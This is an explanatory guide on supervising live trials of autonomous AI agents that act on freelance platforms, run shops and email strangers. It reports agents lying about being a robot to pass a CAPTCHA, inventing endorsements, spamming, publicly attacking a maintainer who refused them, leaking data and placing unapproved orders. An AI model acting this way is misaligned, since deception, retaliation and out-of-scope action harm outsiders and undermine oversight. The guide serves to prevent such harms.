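# Supervising live experiments with autonomous AI agents, such as agents on freelance platforms

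## What a live experiment with an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. A live experiment with an agent is a trial in which those actions affect real people, accounts or money. Companies, charities and journalists ran several such trials in 2025 and 2026. In some, agents managed a shop, supervised an intern or sent invoices to strangers.

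The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. An outside party is anyone the agent affects who did not agree to take part in the experiment. Outside parties make live experiments hard to supervise because there may be hundreds of them, and many will not know about the experiment.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness (called "scaffolding" in older papers), carries out the actions it writes. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt with the goal and the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning, then writes its next action. The harness executes that action, for example by running a command or operating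 a browser, and adds the action and its result to the prompt. The cycle repeats with the longer prompt until the agent returns an answer or a person ends the run.

The AI Village, a public project in which more than 15 agents pursue goals that usually last a week, uses the same loop with a screen. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the model picks a tool from a menu ("click at these coordinates"), a server performs the click, and the model gets a screenshot of the result. Each prompt contains basic information from the staff, the agent's own memory and the most recent events. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the system prompts the agent every 40 actions or so to note what it will need later. The note is added to the agent's memory, and the model no longer sees the rest. Binksmith mentions agents that leave out that they have a Twitter account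 and never post again. An agent can presumably lose track of a promise to a client in the same way, or of an instruction that the operator did not write into the fixed part of the prompt.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The experiment tests the behaviour of all of S, so an operator who gives the same model a new tool or wider permissions has started a different trial. An experiment is live when E is the real environment, such as the actual website, rather than a copy used for a laboratory test. Zhu and Cai do not count the people affected by the agent as part of U. Those people delegated nothing, and they need their own ways to learn what is happening, to object and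 to get redress.

### The roles an agent can take

An agent acting as a worker bids for jobs. A freelance platform is a website where clients post jobs and workers bid for them, and the platform usually holds the payment until the client accepts the work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how this works on Freelancer.com, one of the largest platforms. A client posts a project, most often with a fixed budget. Workers submit bids, which are free but count against a monthly allowance that a paid membership can raise. An algorithm then ranks the bids for the client, partly on the bidders' past reviews. The client pays through the platform, typically in instalments tied to milestones. Clients cannot see how good a worker is before they hire. This problem is central to the simulated market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), where agents bid against one another and no real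 client can lose anything. In *25 Bids, 0 Acceptances*, a blog author called Aurora claims to be an autonomous agent that bid on several live marketplaces over 48 hours and won nothing, though the only evidence is the post itself.

An agent can also be the client, in which case the person it deals with is a worker whose pay depends on it. RentAHuman, which opened in 2026, attracted publicity as a market where agents could hire people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that the platform's own data labelled some of the hiring accounts as agents or bots. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts what happened to Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter who signed up to the site. He hesitated over a $110 delivery job, and the agent that had offered it sent him ten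 messages in 24 hours.

Andon Labs, a start-up, has put agents in charge of shops. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent named Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Shoppers pick up a phone to talk to Luna, which takes the payment (Hoodline, 2026). To hire staff, Luna advertised on job sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful, the founders told Good Morning America. Two people took full-time jobs, and Andon Labs itself employs them, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that the agent in the company's later café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and the staff had to explain why they could not cook them. The journalist Evan Ratliff put a human intern under an agent's supervision. The agent fired the intern by voicemail and then wrote to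 her as if she still worked there, according to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

Outreach is a message or post by the agent to someone who did not contact it first. It needs only an email address, not a shop or a platform, and it reaches the most people for the least effort. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) is the clearest example. The start-up gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. The agents sent 2,797 emails that the company counts as spam, and they invoiced strangers for $12,431. Agents in the AI Village have also written to strangers. The roles overlap, because an agent with a business to grow and no customers will probably turn to outreach, whatever its operator intended.

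### Why run such trials at all

The scientific case for live experiments is that laboratory tests leave out much of what matters. Kinniment and colleagues argue that risk depends on how AI systems behave in real-world environments, while benchmarks mostly measure short, self-contained tasks. Zhu and Cai add that a benchmark can measure success accurately and still omit real credentials and the people affected. Simulated clients also present only the difficulties their designers gave them.

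People run live trials for a mix of reasons. Andon Labs describes its deployments as tests of safety and alignment, meaning whether the agent does what people intend. But Moneywise, citing another outlet, reports that co-founder Backlund said the company mainly wants to show that AI can hire and manage people, so that the public can form an opinion. An earlier trial by Bottleneck Labs, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, had a commercial aim. It tested whether an agent with a bank account, a card, an email address and a working app could produce business results. After 24 hours, the agent had earned nothing and its $350 had shrunk to $250.50. None of these aims is improper, but when a trial is also a demonstration, its operator has a reason to keep the agent running even when it would be safer to pause. That is one reason to have someone else review the plan.

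Most live trials run each model only once, over a few days, in a setting that nobody can restore for a second attempt. A single run can show that a failure is possible, but it gives almost no idea how often the failure would occur, and publicity about the trials tends to hide this limit. Live trials are therefore mainly useful for discovering kinds of trouble that no one had thought to simulate.

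However, a live experiment doesn't shield outsiders from the agent's actions, as a laboratory test does, unless the operator builds in that protection. In one of the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues, an agent had to obtain a student's password with a fraudulent email. The student had consented, and human overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves and played the student's part, so nobody outside the test was harmed whether the agent succeeded or failed. Bottleneck Labs, by contrast, ran its agents live. It voided their invoices immediately, but an operator can't give back the time a stranger has already spent wondering about a bill.

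### The TaskRabbit worker and the 2023 paper

The best-known early case comes from the testing of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, briefly describes what happened when the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer.

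According to *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' own account of the evaluation, the idea of hiring someone came from the researchers, not the model. They told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and gave it the task of hiring a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They also supplied a TaskRabbit login, an email account, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. The model had no browser at the time, so a researcher followed its instructions for typing and clicking and reported back in text what the page showed.

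The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose the worker and answered his questions, and the worker opened the account. The login page then showed another CAPTCHA. In its reasoning, the model proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would not have worked. A researcher replaced that line of reasoning with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to him. The lie came a few messages later, and the written record of the run, which marks human-written reasoning in a separate colour, attributes it to the model. The run failed because the puzzle had expired by the time the model went to enter the last answer, and the researcher did not want to press the worker any further.

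In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes, who led the team, defended using a human to browse for the model, saying that working browsing tools were clearly coming. Barnes added that staff sometimes chose the best of several outputs or corrected particular mistakes to estimate what a better-trained model might manage. That is a reasonable way to look for an upper limit on ability, but it makes the episode weak evidence of independence. OpenAI also reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The episode still shows that the model, when questioned, wrote a false statement to a real person without having been told to lie. The researchers shared in the deception, though, because they had invented "Mary". ARC Evals did not record any consent from the worker or any later explanation to him.

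The same team, by then renamed METR, published the study by Kinniment and colleagues at the end of 2023. The study defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a set of abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing and improving copies of oneself, and changing strategy when one fails. It gave freelance work and cybercrime as examples of ways to make money. Freelancing entered the safety literature this way, as something an agent out of human control might do to fund itself. The researchers did not test freelancing. Their 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to the phishing exercise, and their four agents completed only the easiest tasks.

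The models in both episodes, GPT-4 and an early Claude, are now several generations old. Agents in 2026 trials browse, make payments and send email without a researcher at the keyboard.

### An example trial

The following trial is invented and uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. An operator runs one agent for four weeks, or 20 working days, on a freelance platform that permits agents. The agent sends 400 proposals and wins 60 jobs at $120 each, so clients pay $7,200 in all. For each job, the agent sends the client eight messages and delivers finished work once.

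| Outward action | Calculation | Whole trial | Per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| Messages to clients | 60 jobs × 8 | 480 | 24 |
| Deliveries | 60 jobs × 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | | 940 | 47 |

The table counts only actions that reach someone outside the operator's team. The clicks, searches and drafts behind them would be far more numerous.

The operator has four means of control. The scope is the set of actions, people and purposes that the operator has authorised, here bidding for jobs on the platform and doing them. An approval step is a point where the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse an action, for instance before it delivers work. A monitor is a person or program that reviews what the agent does and raises an alarm. A stopping rule is a condition, written before the experiment starts, under which the operator pauses or ends it.

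If each of the 400 proposals goes to a different client, 340 clients get nothing from the agent except one more bid to read. These proposals count as outreach because the clients did not contact this agent, though it is a mild form because they invited bids. The other freelancers who bid for the 60 jobs the agent won lost those jobs to it, even though they may never exchange a word with it.

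## Listing the harms to people who deal with the agent

Before an agent gets an account or any money, its operator should write down the ways it could harm other people. Later decisions about access, limits and monitoring depend on this list, because it is hard to choose a control without knowing which harm it should prevent.

### How to draw up the list

The operator can start by listing every action the agent's tools allow that could affect other people, such as sending a message, posting in public, making a payment, or delivering a file. The tools matter more than the task, because an agent with a browser can post on any site that lets it open an account, even if its job is bookkeeping. The operator then notes beside each action who it could affect. Clients are easy to think of, but the operator may forget a customer whose name appears in a client's spreadsheet, or a rival who loses work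 to the agent.

Each entry records who is exposed, what could happen to them, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the person agreed to the risk. It helps to check every group for the same harms: false claims, wasted time, lost money, leaked private information, a damaged reputation, and actions outside the agent's scope. Consent needs its own column because hiring a freelancer means accepting some risk of poor work, but not agreeing to take part in an experiment.

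Likelihood is the hardest column to fill in, because nobody knows how often agents harm outsiders. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched about 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified nearly 700 incidents, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Agenten*. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, which the newspaper suggests may partly reflect the popularity of OpenClaw, a program that makes agents fairly easy to set up. These figures don't give a rate, because nobody counted the agents that caused no trouble or the incidents that no one posted about.

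Tests before the trial give the operator a rough upper limit on how often the agent makes false claims. If it makes none in 100 test messages, the true rate is, by the statistical rule of three, no more than about 3 in 100 messages, with 95% confidence. At that limit, about 14 of the 480 client messages in the example trial would contain a false claim. The rule assumes that the test messages resemble the real ones and that errors occur independently. The second assumption often fails with agents, because an agent that saves a mistake in its memory can repeat it in every later message.

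### False claims

In autumn 2025, the staff of the AI Village gave its agents the goal of reducing global poverty, and one agent, Claude Opus 4.1, built a web tool for checking whether a person qualifies for benefits. Four Claude agents emailed charities to promote the tool, and later emailed games journalists and podcast hosts to promote a puzzle game. Over two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

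Heifer International was the only charity that answered. Two of its representatives wrote back separately, and both said no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that a reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". The agents exaggerated the claim further in later emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when another agent had done so. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

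Opus 4.1 had received one of the two refusals and interpreted it correctly. Its memory contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, but it repeated the claim. Tekofsky found no statement in the agents' reasoning about these emails that they intended to lie. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the project later reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would fabricate something and then did.

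For a list of harms, who might rely on the claim matters more than what the agent intended. A charity that believed the emails might have directed poor families to a tool that no charity had checked. Heifer also belongs on the list, because the agents used its name as an endorsement when it had only refused. An operator who lists only the people the agent contacts will miss others it writes about.

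The first emails about the puzzle game were mostly accurate. After five to ten emails, the agents were claiming that teachers and healthcare organisations used the game, and one was quoting testimonials it had made up. An operator who checked only the first few emails could easily have concluded that the agents were reliable. Agents that sent fewer emails weren't always honest either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sent seven each, and Gemini's were truthful, but GPT-5's included invented endorsements.

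The invented addresses limited the damage, but an operator can't count on that happening again. Tekofsky's review of the year describes the models of late 2025 as more truthful and much more effective than earlier ones. A newer agent may make fewer false claims and still do more harm, because more of its emails arrive.

### Unwanted contact and wasted time

For Christmas 2025, the AI Village staff told the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. The software developer Simon Willison pieced together the events from the project's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025). The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change, which makes GitHub show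 the author's email. It then typed the message over several sessions. It recorded success after checking that Gmail had confirmed the sending and that the number of sent emails had gone from 58 to 59.

The agent carefully checked that the email had been sent, but it had no procedure for considering whether Pike would want it. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry, and his complaint was not about accuracy. The email ended with a notice that the project publishes conversations with the agent by default, so Pike could not have replied privately. Because the agent signed with the name of its model, some people blamed Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in the experiment.

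Willison argues that the project's staff misunderstood the problem when they wrote about the autumn emails. Agents will obviously make mistakes, he says, but the staff should not have let them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, replied that the time wasted was probably "pretty minimal". He conceded that people reacted more negatively than the staff would have predicted, and that the staff should probably have acted sooner. The staff have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

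Suppose that an unwanted email takes up roughly two minutes of its reader's time. If all 300 of the autumn emails had arrived, they would have taken ten hours of strangers' time. The few dozen that did arrive took perhaps one or two hours. If lost time is the only harm, Binksmith is about right.

ColonistOne, an agent run by Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, sent 2,150 emails between June and early September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, which draws on interviews with both Parnell and the agent. Most went to researchers in fields such as ecology and philosophy. The agent described a result from its own work and asked whether it was already known in the researcher's field. About 60 people replied. If each email took two minutes to read and each reply took 15 minutes to write, recipients spent about 72 hours reading and another 15 replying. Parnell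 pays $80 to $100 a month to run the agent, so about $300 in running costs took up roughly 87 hours of other people's time. Not all of that time was wasted, since some recipients chose to engage with the agent, but others were angry or told it not to write again.

The burden is also uneven, which an average of two minutes doesn't show. That figure clearly doesn't describe Pike's experience. Some people hear from many agents. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) mentions a philosopher who received over 50 messages in a week from agents on one platform. Each operator sees only its own small share of that total. DB Pro, a software company, wrote on its blog that two emails it had received from agents were relevant, brief and open about how they were produced, but it thought trouble would begin when an agent's owner took good writing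 as permission to send at any scale.

Good writing also makes such email harder to classify. Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, which emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* explains as substantially similar content sent at scale without verifiable permission. ColonistOne told Hindustan Times that each of its letters went to one named researcher about that person's own work, sold nothing and disclosed that the sender was an AI. It also had a limit of 50 emails a day. Those are real courtesies, but a person has to put some effort into each individual letter, and that effort used to keep the numbers down. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, considers personalised promotion by AI worse than an ordinary mass mailing because he finds its show of personal interest dishonest.

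Following Willison's rule also takes time. At two minutes per email, a person would spend ten hours reviewing the AI Village's 300 emails and 72 hours reviewing ColonistOne's 2,150. But this would shift a burden from strangers to the operator, who would then have a good reason to send fewer emails. Review would probably have stopped the claims about Heifer, since both refusals were in the agents' inboxes. It might not have stopped the email to Pike, because a reviewer who shared the staff's expectations could have approved a polite and accurate thank-you note. The reviewer has to consider both whether the message is true and whether the stranger should hear from the agent at all.

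Willison has the better argument about unsolicited messages. The time lost is often small, but the operator can't tell in advance which recipient will be badly upset, and no recipient agreed to the risk. His argument is weaker for a client who has posted a job and expects bids.

The list should also include people who object to an agent's emails. One professor complained to Parnell about ColonistOne, and the agent then emailed the professor to criticise their "escalation strategy". Other recipients can't find anyone to complain to. After an agent wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, the student who ran it took most of a month to come forward, Fast Company Middle East reports.

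### Damaged reputation

A single public post can do more harm to one person than thousands of emails do to their readers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent researched his background and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It then posted a link on the project's page with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

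The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement, which describes very little supervision. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had not read the attack before it appeared, and after hearing of the negative reaction told the agent only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for another six days. The operator had put it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected the operator's own data, but the statement describes no similar precaution for anyone else.

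No outsider has seen the agent's full activity logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he gives his evidence for each. For example, the code change, the attack and a later apology all happened within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the research and long posts came too fast for a person to have done them by hand.

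An operator has to plan for harm that the agent does without being directed to, and in this case that harm seems to have needed no unusual instructions. The file that defined the agent's personality included "Don't stand down" and called the agent a "scientific programming God", but it also told the agent not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

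About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post attacking him. The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the case and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The blog AI Weirdness notes that Shambaugh worries an employer's AI system might one day find the attack and repeat it as fact.

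This kind of damage is very hard to reverse. The original post stayed up after the agent apologized, and deleting a post doesn't remove copies or change the minds of people who have read it. Deletion can even hurt the victim by removing the public record, which is why Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online.

Few operators would have listed this exact event beforehand. Tekofsky makes a similar point about the AI Village, where the failures "could have been foreseen" but their form and severity were hard to predict. It therefore makes sense to write entries broadly. The entry "The agent publishes something damaging about a person who refused it" would have covered this case, and it applies to any agent that can post in public and will sometimes be refused.

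### Private information, money and scope

An agent called Gaskell emailed a reporter at Semafor about a tech networking event that seven agents were organising under the supervision of three people. When the reporter asked which other journalists it had contacted, Gaskell refused to say and called its media list confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell handed them over, with the journalists' names and some of its correspondence with them. An operator who tests for leaks only by asking for confidential information directly could miss this one.

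Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents don't distinguish between public and private conversation. An agent that works for several clients at once could similarly fail to keep their files private. The people named in those files would be the most exposed, since they may not know that the agent exists.

Gaskell's logs also recorded that another agent had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and had lost its email access as a result. Such an order can cost the operator money, or the caterer if the operator cancels late or refuses to pay, so suppliers belong on the list too.

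The catering order was plainly outside the agent's scope, but ColonistOne's emails are harder to judge. Parnell had asked ColonistOne to market The Colony, a social network for AI agents, and had given it an email address. About 50 of its 2,150 emails pitched stories to journalists, which fits that purpose. Nearly all the others asked researchers about their fields, which is hard to call marketing. Parnell told Hindustan Times that he let the emails continue because he wanted to give the agent creative autonomy. He had approved email for marketing, and by not intervening he in effect approved other uses. To prevent this, the list should pair each tool with its purpose, so that "email used for anything except marketing" appears as a possible harm.

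Outreach within the agreed purpose can also cause trouble. *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, a post by ColonistOne, describes a pitch it sent to a large engineering newsletter. The newsletter's filter blocked the sender's whole domain, which can also stop email from anyone else who uses it.

### The list for the example trial

The table below applies the method to the invented freelance trial. As before, each proposal goes to a different client. The table assumes that a client takes one minute to read a proposal and that one job in 20 goes wrong. The other likelihoods are judgements, which the operator should revise after testing.

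| Who is exposed | What could happen | How likely | How bad | Can anyone undo it? | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 clients who receive a proposal | The agent claims experience it doesn't have | Likely without checks | A client may hire on false grounds | Yes, before the client hires | To receive bids, but not false ones |
| 340 clients who don't hire the agent | They read one more bid | Almost certain | 1 minute each, 5 hours 40 minutes in all | No | To receive bids |
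| 60 clients who hire the agent | The work is late or faulty | About 3 clients | $120 each, $360 in all, plus delays | The money, but not the delay | To the job, and to the trial only if told |
| People named in clients' files | The agent sends their details to someone else | Unlikely in any one message, but there are 480 | Possibly severe | No | No |
| A client who criticises the agent | The agent attacks the client in public | Rare | Severe for that person | Hardly | No |
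| Rival freelancers | They lose 60 jobs to the agent | Certain | Up to $7,200 between them | No | To compete, but perhaps not with an agent |

The operator should deal first with the leaked details and the public attack. Probably neither would happen in most trials of this size, but the people affected never agreed to the risk, and nobody could fully repair the harm. Better supervision would do little for the rival freelancers, who lose the most when the agent works well. The operator can reduce their losses only by having the agent take fewer jobs.

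## Choosing how much of the real world the agent needs

Before opening any accounts, the operator should decide what they need to learn from the trial, then give the agent only as much real-world exposure as that requires. An agent that never contacts clients, for example, cannot lie to them. The trials so far fall into roughly four levels of exposure.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What a trial can show | What it can't show | Who bears the risk |
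|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Files from finished jobs | Whether the work is good enough | How the agent treats clients | The operator, who pays for the runs |
| Closed trial | People who know about the trial, with real goods or money | How the agent bargains and responds to pressure | How strangers would treat it | The participants, usually up to a known sum |
| Staffed business | Employees, applicants, shoppers and suppliers | Whether the agent can keep a business going for months | How often the same failures would happen elsewhere | The staff and the public, as well as the operator |
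| Open access | Almost anyone with an email address or a website | Whom the agent approaches when it can approach anybody | How often the same failures would happen again | Strangers |

### Offline replay

In an offline replay, the agent gets the brief and files that a freelancer once worked from, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) replayed 240 jobs this way in *Remote Labor Index*. The team, mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI, collected finished projects from Upwork freelancers and removed or replaced all personal details. Half of the jobs had cost $200 or less, and half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The agent passes a job if at least two of three evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal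 to the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs, or six out of 240. By July 2026, the record was 15.8%. *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that in the ranking of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 jobs, and the next model reached 21.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the same figures but takes them from comparisons published by Anthropic, which makes both models. An operator who relied on the 2025 result would now badly underestimate what an agent can do.

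Better models explain only part of the rise, because the later agents also had a much more generous setup. At the start, each agent could spend at most $30 per job. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the models it tested in 2026 had up to 24 hours per job and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each delivery until it approved the work or the money ran out. An operator who runs the same model in a cheaper harness could get much worse work, so the published score can't replace a replay with the operator's own system.

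Success also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents did best on sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety found that their success rate did not fall as the time a human needed went up. Bidding only for small jobs is therefore not enough to make a trial safe, and an operator has to replay the kinds of job that the agent will bid for.

People should grade the agent's work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliveries, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one job, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might well have paid for it. An evaluator who opens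 the files can catch this kind of false delivery before any client is involved.

Upwork has also tested agents on more than 300 completed jobs. But it was studying its own market and has a commercial interest in the results, so they need an independent check.

The main weakness of offline replay is that nobody answers back. The Remote Labor Index leaves out every job that needs direct contact with a client, so even a perfect score would reveal nothing about how an agent handles a complaint. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job consists of finding out what the client wants. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tried agents on its own work, where the agent has to gather the context itself. The best two models scored 65% on average,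 as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. In a later round with six models, including Fable 5.2, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A simulation can stand in for some of the people missing from a replay. In the simulated job market described earlier, agents compete for work, and in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, they run an imaginary vending machine business. Both are as harmless to outsiders as a replay.

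### Closed trials

In a closed trial, the agent deals with real people who know it is an AI. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout, and the customers were Anthropic's employees. The agent's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

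Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its email tool for contacting wholesalers could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sells for $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March, it invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee of the company corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

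Anthropic's employees could laugh about the blazer in a way that a stranger waiting for a delivery could not. Because the email tool was fake, the threat to change suppliers couldn't lead to a dispute with a real company. The invented payment account was more serious because customers could have lost real money. Even in a closed trial, the operator needs to check where each payment goes.

If an agent behaves strangely in a partly faked trial, the operator can't be sure that it would behave the same way if everything were real. Anthropic mentions that its agent Claudius discovered some of the deception in its trial, including that it was using Slack when it had been told it was using email. Anthropic couldn't establish what triggered Claudius's strange behaviour.

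Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used newer models and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now browse the web but still couldn't pay for anything, so a person had to check each purchase. New instructions required it to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less than it first appeared. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

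The most useful discoveries came from the customers. One employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a request that the designer of a simulation probably wouldn't have thought of. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

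Employees who are trying to trick an agent will find its weaknesses faster than ordinary shoppers would, so their success is a poor guide to how often ordinary shoppers would have problems. Anthropic's employees also got bored, and the company eventually gave the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to get fresh attempts. An operator can do the same on a small scale by recruiting new participants for each round.

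Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of $100, and an agent interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained with one another on Slack for a week, and no human could approve or refuse a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

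Other operators could copy the way this design limited risk. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. By comparing the prices of items that sold in more than one copy, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. Participants didn't know which model represented them, but nobody lost money by having the weaker one, because Anthropic never carried out the trades in those markets.

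Participants also did not notice the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. An operator should therefore not take a lack of complaints as evidence that an agent is treating people well.

### A real business with staff

At Andon Market, the agent, Luna, deals with employees, job applicants and anyone who walks in. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that Luna also failed to schedule a worker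 for one day.

Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so the company bears the cost if Luna runs the shop badly. Fortune reports that the workers also have full legal protection. This arrangement is probably the best safeguard in the trial, and any operator whose agent manages people should adopt it.

But it covers only those two people. Most of the 20 applicants Luna invited to interview got no job, and the disclosure they received at interview was incomplete. Applicants who don't know the facts can't sensibly decide whether to spend time on the application. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna also lied about what it had done in the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry is weak evidence because it is AI-generated,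 but if it is right, guaranteed pay would not have protected the staff from surveillance.

Unlike a test of a few hours, a shop that stays open for months can reveal how an agent copes with the results of its own earlier decisions, such as a stockroom full of candles. But an operator wouldn't need a shop to discover the overordering or the missed shift. Claudius had already shown poor judgement about stock while dealing with Anthropic employees, and an operator can test an agent's scheduling with invented staff and holidays. That test should come before the agent draws up a rota for real employees.

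### Open access

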